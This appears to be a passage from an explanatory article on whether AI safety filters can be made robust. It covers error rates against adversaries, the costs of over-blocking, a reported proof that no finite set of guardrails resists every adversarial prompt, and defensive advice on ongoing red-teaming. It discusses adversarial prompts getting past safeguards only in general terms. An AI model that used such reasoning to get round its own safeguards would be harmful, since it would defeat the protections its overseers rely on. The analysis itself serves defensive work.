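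The reply therefore works for ordinary use but not for adversaries. Suppose one use in 10,000 is by an adversary who gets an unsafe output past the filter 10 per cent of the time. In a million uses, adversaries will then get about ten unsafe outputs past the filter, however low its error rate is for everyone else. For policies that no filter can enforce exactly, Amer and colleagues recommend stating which errors are tolerable, how often, in what kind of use and against what kind of adversary.

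They also warn against treating over-blocks as harmless. A filter that blocks everything unfamiliar might block a warning about a danger or the information needed to fix a security flaw. Their theorem doesn't show that this happens, but a developer who adopts a stricter filter to stop adversaries should consider that what it withholds may also make people less safe.

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by one of its scientists that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev (2025) derives this from Gödel's theorem in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. The claim can't hold for every policy, because a filter that searches every output for a banned string will catch it whatever the prompt. The claim is more plausible for policies about meaning, because an adversary can express the same thing in endless ways.

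Vassilev gives developers practical advice that doesn't depend on the proof. They should keep searching for prompts that defeat their safeguards, update the safeguards whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new weakness take more resources than attackers have.
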